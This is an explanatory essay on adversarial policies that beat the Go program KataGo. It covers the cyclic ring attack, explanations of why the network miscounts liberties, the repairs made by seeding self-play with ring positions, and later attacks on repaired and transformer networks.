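Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group with two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can never fill both. Players call a group dead if it can't avoid capture, and they often leave it on the board. A superko rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

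KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, each of which extends the exploration by one step. For KataGo's networks from late 2023 onwards, 64 visits per move are enough to play better than any human.

### An opponent trained to find mistakes

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how to train an attacker by victim-play. The attacker is a smaller network that learns much as KataGo did, except that it plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trains only on its own moves, so it doesn't learn to imitate KataGo. During its search, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which lets it plan for mistakes that a better player wouldn't make. This requires the ability to run KataGo's network on chosen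 positions, but not access to its weights.

The attacker starts with random weights and would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so it first plays an early version with no search. When it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or one that searches more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a fixed rule that prevented early passes, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. In ordinary play, the version with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against the version without it when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits. The paper describes the two as about equally strong, but both results are more than two standard errors below an even score, so the rule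 may have weakened KataGo slightly.

Training a new attacker against the protected version produced the cyclic attack. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it, as an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberty. KataGo's estimated win probability usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

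This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer. It otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Why a large ring misleads the network

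KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in early 2023. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that at each layer a point on the board receives information only from its neighbours. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. If stone i touches $\ell_i$ liberties of its own, its total after k rounds of passing is roughly

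$$L_i(k)=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\ell_{i+j}.$$

The sum is correct for a line of stones because it stops at the two ends, but a ring has no ends, so the sum keeps going round and counts the same liberties again. For example, in a ring of 20 stones with five liberties, each stone's sum covers 81 stones after 40 rounds, which is about four times round the ring. The total is then about 20 liberties instead of five, so a ring close to capture looks very safe to the network.

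Wu supported this by editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement consistently went away. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* adds evidence from inside the network. Changing one stone in a position with a ring strongly changed the network's activity, mainly in a few channels of one layer. Later training on rings changed activity in those channels in a similar way.

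Self-play put little pressure on the network to learn a better method. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He was over 70% confident in the general explanation, that the convolutional network had too little relevant data. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum discussion, he added that even when the simple count is wrong, the ring often survives, in which case the mistake does no harm.

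He also wrote there that he had found the same weakness in other Go programs a couple of years earlier. The misjudgement was therefore known before the attack, but it hardly mattered because ordinary opponents almost never produced such positions. The attacker made those positions reachable, so the gap in coverage became a competence hole.

Filling the hole takes more than showing the network a ring. Wu notes that there are many distinct tactical cases, some harder to learn than others. The ring can vary in size and location, the group inside it in shape, and the surrounding stones in their number of liberties. These features combine, so just three features with ten possibilities each would give 1,000 cases.

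### Starting self-play from rings

Since December 2022, KataGo has started a fraction of a percent of its self-play games from hand-written positions that already contain a ring. That share grew as online players found more cases. These games are targeted synthetic data because KataGo generates the play that follows each starting position.

In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, another forum discussion, Wu describes how the learning progressed from simpler steps to harder ones. In one kind of position, the network first had to learn that the ring could be captured after several correct moves, and that the player should keep filling liberties. Only then could it learn the move that starts the sequence, because until then the search would not rate that move highly. Wu saw the first hint that the network was learning this starting move after about 22 successive networks had trained on rings.

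The repair worked against the original attacker, which by May 2023 won 0 of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits and 119 of 2,050 (about 6%) at a single visit.

The effect on ordinary strength is less certain. Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated d points above an opponent should win with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of games. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the networks of December 2023 and May 2024 had ratings of 3,951 and 3,967 at 64 visits, both above the highest human rating recorded at the time, 3,877. According to the KataGo training site, a larger network released in May 2024 was expected to be by far the strongest yet for a given number of visits. So there is no sign that the seeded games did serious harm. But these networks also had more self-play or a new design, either of which could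 hide a small loss of strength. Measuring any such loss would require training the same network with and without the seeded games.

Wu had used the method before, on the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult sequence of opening moves in a corner that early versions of KataGo misplayed. He added positions from the sequence to self-play, which corrected the problem in the larger networks. The smaller networks were trained before he did this, and Wu warned that they could still be very bad at the opening. In total, 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions that rarely occur in ordinary self-play.

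Tseng and colleagues later trained a different Go network without these hand-made positions. Ryan Li, a professional player, beat the network after it misplayed the Flying Dagger. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that Li agreed to avoid the pattern in the rematch, which the network won. This is one lost game, and the network had far less training than KataGo, but it fits the view that ordinary self-play does not reliably correct this weakness and that the added positions did.

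### New attackers against the repaired networks

A repair that works against one opponent may fail against the next. After further training against repaired networks, the original attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In work published between 2024 and 2025, Tseng and colleagues repeated this training against two later networks.

| KataGo network | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to KataGo's |
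|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
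| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The original paper put its attacker's compute at 14% of KataGo's. The table gives 10% because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's compute.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training data. The cyclic attacker had beaten every earlier network of the same design that Tseng and colleagues tested, including those released after more self-play. After the change, its win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The gift attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 0% over 200 games at 512 visits. The sudden drop after a long run of successful attacks is good evidence that the targeted positions closed these particular gaps and that ordinary self-play alone had not.

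Training the attacker that beat the May 2024 network then took only 293 more GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on an Nvidia V100 processor. KataGo had used about 41,500, so the further training used less than 1% as much compute. The 9% in the table is larger because it includes all the training the attacker inherited from earlier versions.

The new attack used a bigger, more oblong ring, which a human can defend against in the same way as before. Pelrine reproduced the attack against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

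### A hole in a familiar shape

The gift attack, which doesn't involve rings, uses a pattern Go players call "sending two, returning one". KataGo adds a stone to one that the attacker can already threaten, and the attacker captures both. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate the position from before KataGo added its stone. The attacker has arranged the board so that, without this capture, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life and KataGo loses the game.

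*Adversarial policies in Go* notes that KataGo has no valid reason to offer the two stones. It had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. The pattern is also small, so the failure cannot come from counting around a long ring. The network apparently missed the combination of this pattern with a dead group whose fate depended on it. An engineer who looked only for unusual shapes could easily have overlooked this combination.

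The new weakness was probably there before the repair, since older networks also misjudged positions from the gift attack when Wu tested them. The gift attacker won no games against the June 2022 network, even at four visits, which could suggest that the training on rings caused the weakness. The more likely reason is that the attacker had specialised in setting up the pattern against the December 2023 network.

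More search defends better against the gift attack than against rings. The loss comes only a few moves after the gift, so a deeper search can find it, and the attacker's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. With a ring, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer waited for other people to find new attacks. To speed this up, Tseng and colleagues started from the June 2022 network and trained a defender against the latest attacker, then the attacker against the improved defender, and repeated this nine times.

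The defender played 18% of its games against a frozen attacker and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves, so a game against the attacker gave half as much data as a self-play game. As a result, about 10% of the training data came from attacks. Tseng and colleagues chose this mixture after several trials. The defender often became much weaker against the original network when 20% or more of the data came from attacks, and it learned to resist the attack more slowly when 5% or less did.

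The final defender lost some strength in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, it was 107 Elo points below the June 2022 network, which beat it in 66% of games, though it was still far stronger than any human. The cause of this decline is uncertain because Tseng and colleagues also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training, including handicap games and variation in the rules.

Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and also resisted earlier attackers. But the final attacker won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training used 26% as much compute as the defender's, counting the compute spent on all previous attackers as part of the defender's total.

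Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers separately, without access to the intermediate defenders. One won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the defender's compute. The other won 91% of games with 9% of the compute. Both found new kinds of ring, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5% of games, and further training had stopped helping them. Nine rounds of training had therefore given the defender some protection when it could search more.

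A failed attack, though, does not prove that a repair worked. Three of the nine attackers did poorly against the defenders they had trained against, so those defenders looked robust. The last attacker later beat all three defenders, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues think the three earlier attackers had got stuck improving a weak version of the attack.

The last attacker also won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. Wu's hand-written positions and the nine rounds of training had exposed the two networks to different rings, but both methods missed some of the same cases.

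Finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 that the defenders used. Generating examples took little compute once somebody knew what to generate.

### A transformer trained from scratch

If passing information between neighbours causes the problem, a vision transformer might avoid it, because it can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play for 563 GPU-days, using KataGo's general method but none of its hand-made positions. They estimate that it reached the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits and exceeded it with 65,536.

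A retrained cyclic attacker beat the transformer in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The attack required a lot of compute this time. The extra training took 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of what the transformer had used, and the attacker's total training compute was more than four and a half times the transformer's.

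Tseng and colleagues give a cleaner demonstration on an 11-by-11 board. They set up a ring in a position that Black was certain to win. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 2%. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also evaluated the original position correctly.

So Wu's account is probably incomplete where it relies on the convolutional design. The transformer could exchange information across the board but still misjudged the ring, perhaps because its self-play contained very few rings. A convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained alongside it had the same weakness. Both networks became vulnerable to the original attacker early in training and remained so as they grew stronger, so more untargeted self-play did not fix the weakness at this scale.

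This experiment changed the network but did not include the repair, so it leaves open whether a transformer would learn rings more generally than a convolutional network if both were trained on the same seeded positions.

### Too few variants, or too little data?

Early in the repair, a contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS* described two possibilities. Go programs might be like image classifiers, which can learn to resist one set of misleading images and remain just as vulnerable to slightly different ones. Or a network might be able to learn the concept of a ring, in which case it would need only a roughly correct idea of it and the search would correct the remaining errors.

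The results up to May 2024 fit the pessimistic view better. KataGo learned to beat every fixed attacker, but new attackers kept winning with rings that a person would treat in the same way as the earlier ones. Search did not fill all the gaps either. The attacker still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move, a thousand times what it needs to play better than any human.

A small absolute number of examples is also an unlikely explanation. KataGo's training data grew by about 1.26 billion positions between the start of the repair and the May 2024 network. If seeded games supplied between 0.08% and 0.3% of these, that is roughly one to four million positions. Many of them must have come from similar starting points, so the network may have needed a greater variety of rings far more than additional games with the same ones.

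The optimistic view still has some support. After the repairs, attackers won less often at high visits than the original attacker had. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that each gain in an attacker's win rate took more compute when retraining against the repaired network than when training against an unrepaired one, and suggests that much more training on attacks could make beating KataGo take too much compute to be practical. Wu's second set of positions also took effect faster than the first, which might mean the network had already learned something general about rings.

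The compute needed to train a successful attacker doesn't show a steady trend, however. Tseng and colleagues started their cyclic attacks on the December 2023 and May 2024 networks from the same earlier attacker. The later network had trained on attacks for longer, but the attacker needed only 293 GPU-days of further training to beat it, compared with 1,098 for the earlier network, and won more often. They attribute this to a slower training schedule and bad luck in the earlier run, not to any difference in robustness. Because runs vary so much, one attacker per network can't show whether attacks are becoming harder.

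A better experiment would train several networks on the same number of seeded games, vary the number of ring types in those games, and then train several new attackers against each network with the same compute. If attacks became steadily less successful as the number of types grew, covering more types would be a workable repair. If new attackers did equally well against all the networks, more examples of this kind would probably not be enough.

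KataGo has changed since these tests. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The article describes patient play for territory in the deciding game and does not mention a ring. The match gives a rough idea of KataGo's ordinary strength, but three games are far too few to show whether the repair weakened it.

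Later that month, the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformers, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than its earlier models. The first transformer joined the main training run on 25 August 2026. Researchers can now test a transformer together with seeded positions at KataGo's full scale. They would have to train new attackers against the new networks, because the win rates from 2023 and 2024 and replays of the old attackers wouldn't be enough for this test.
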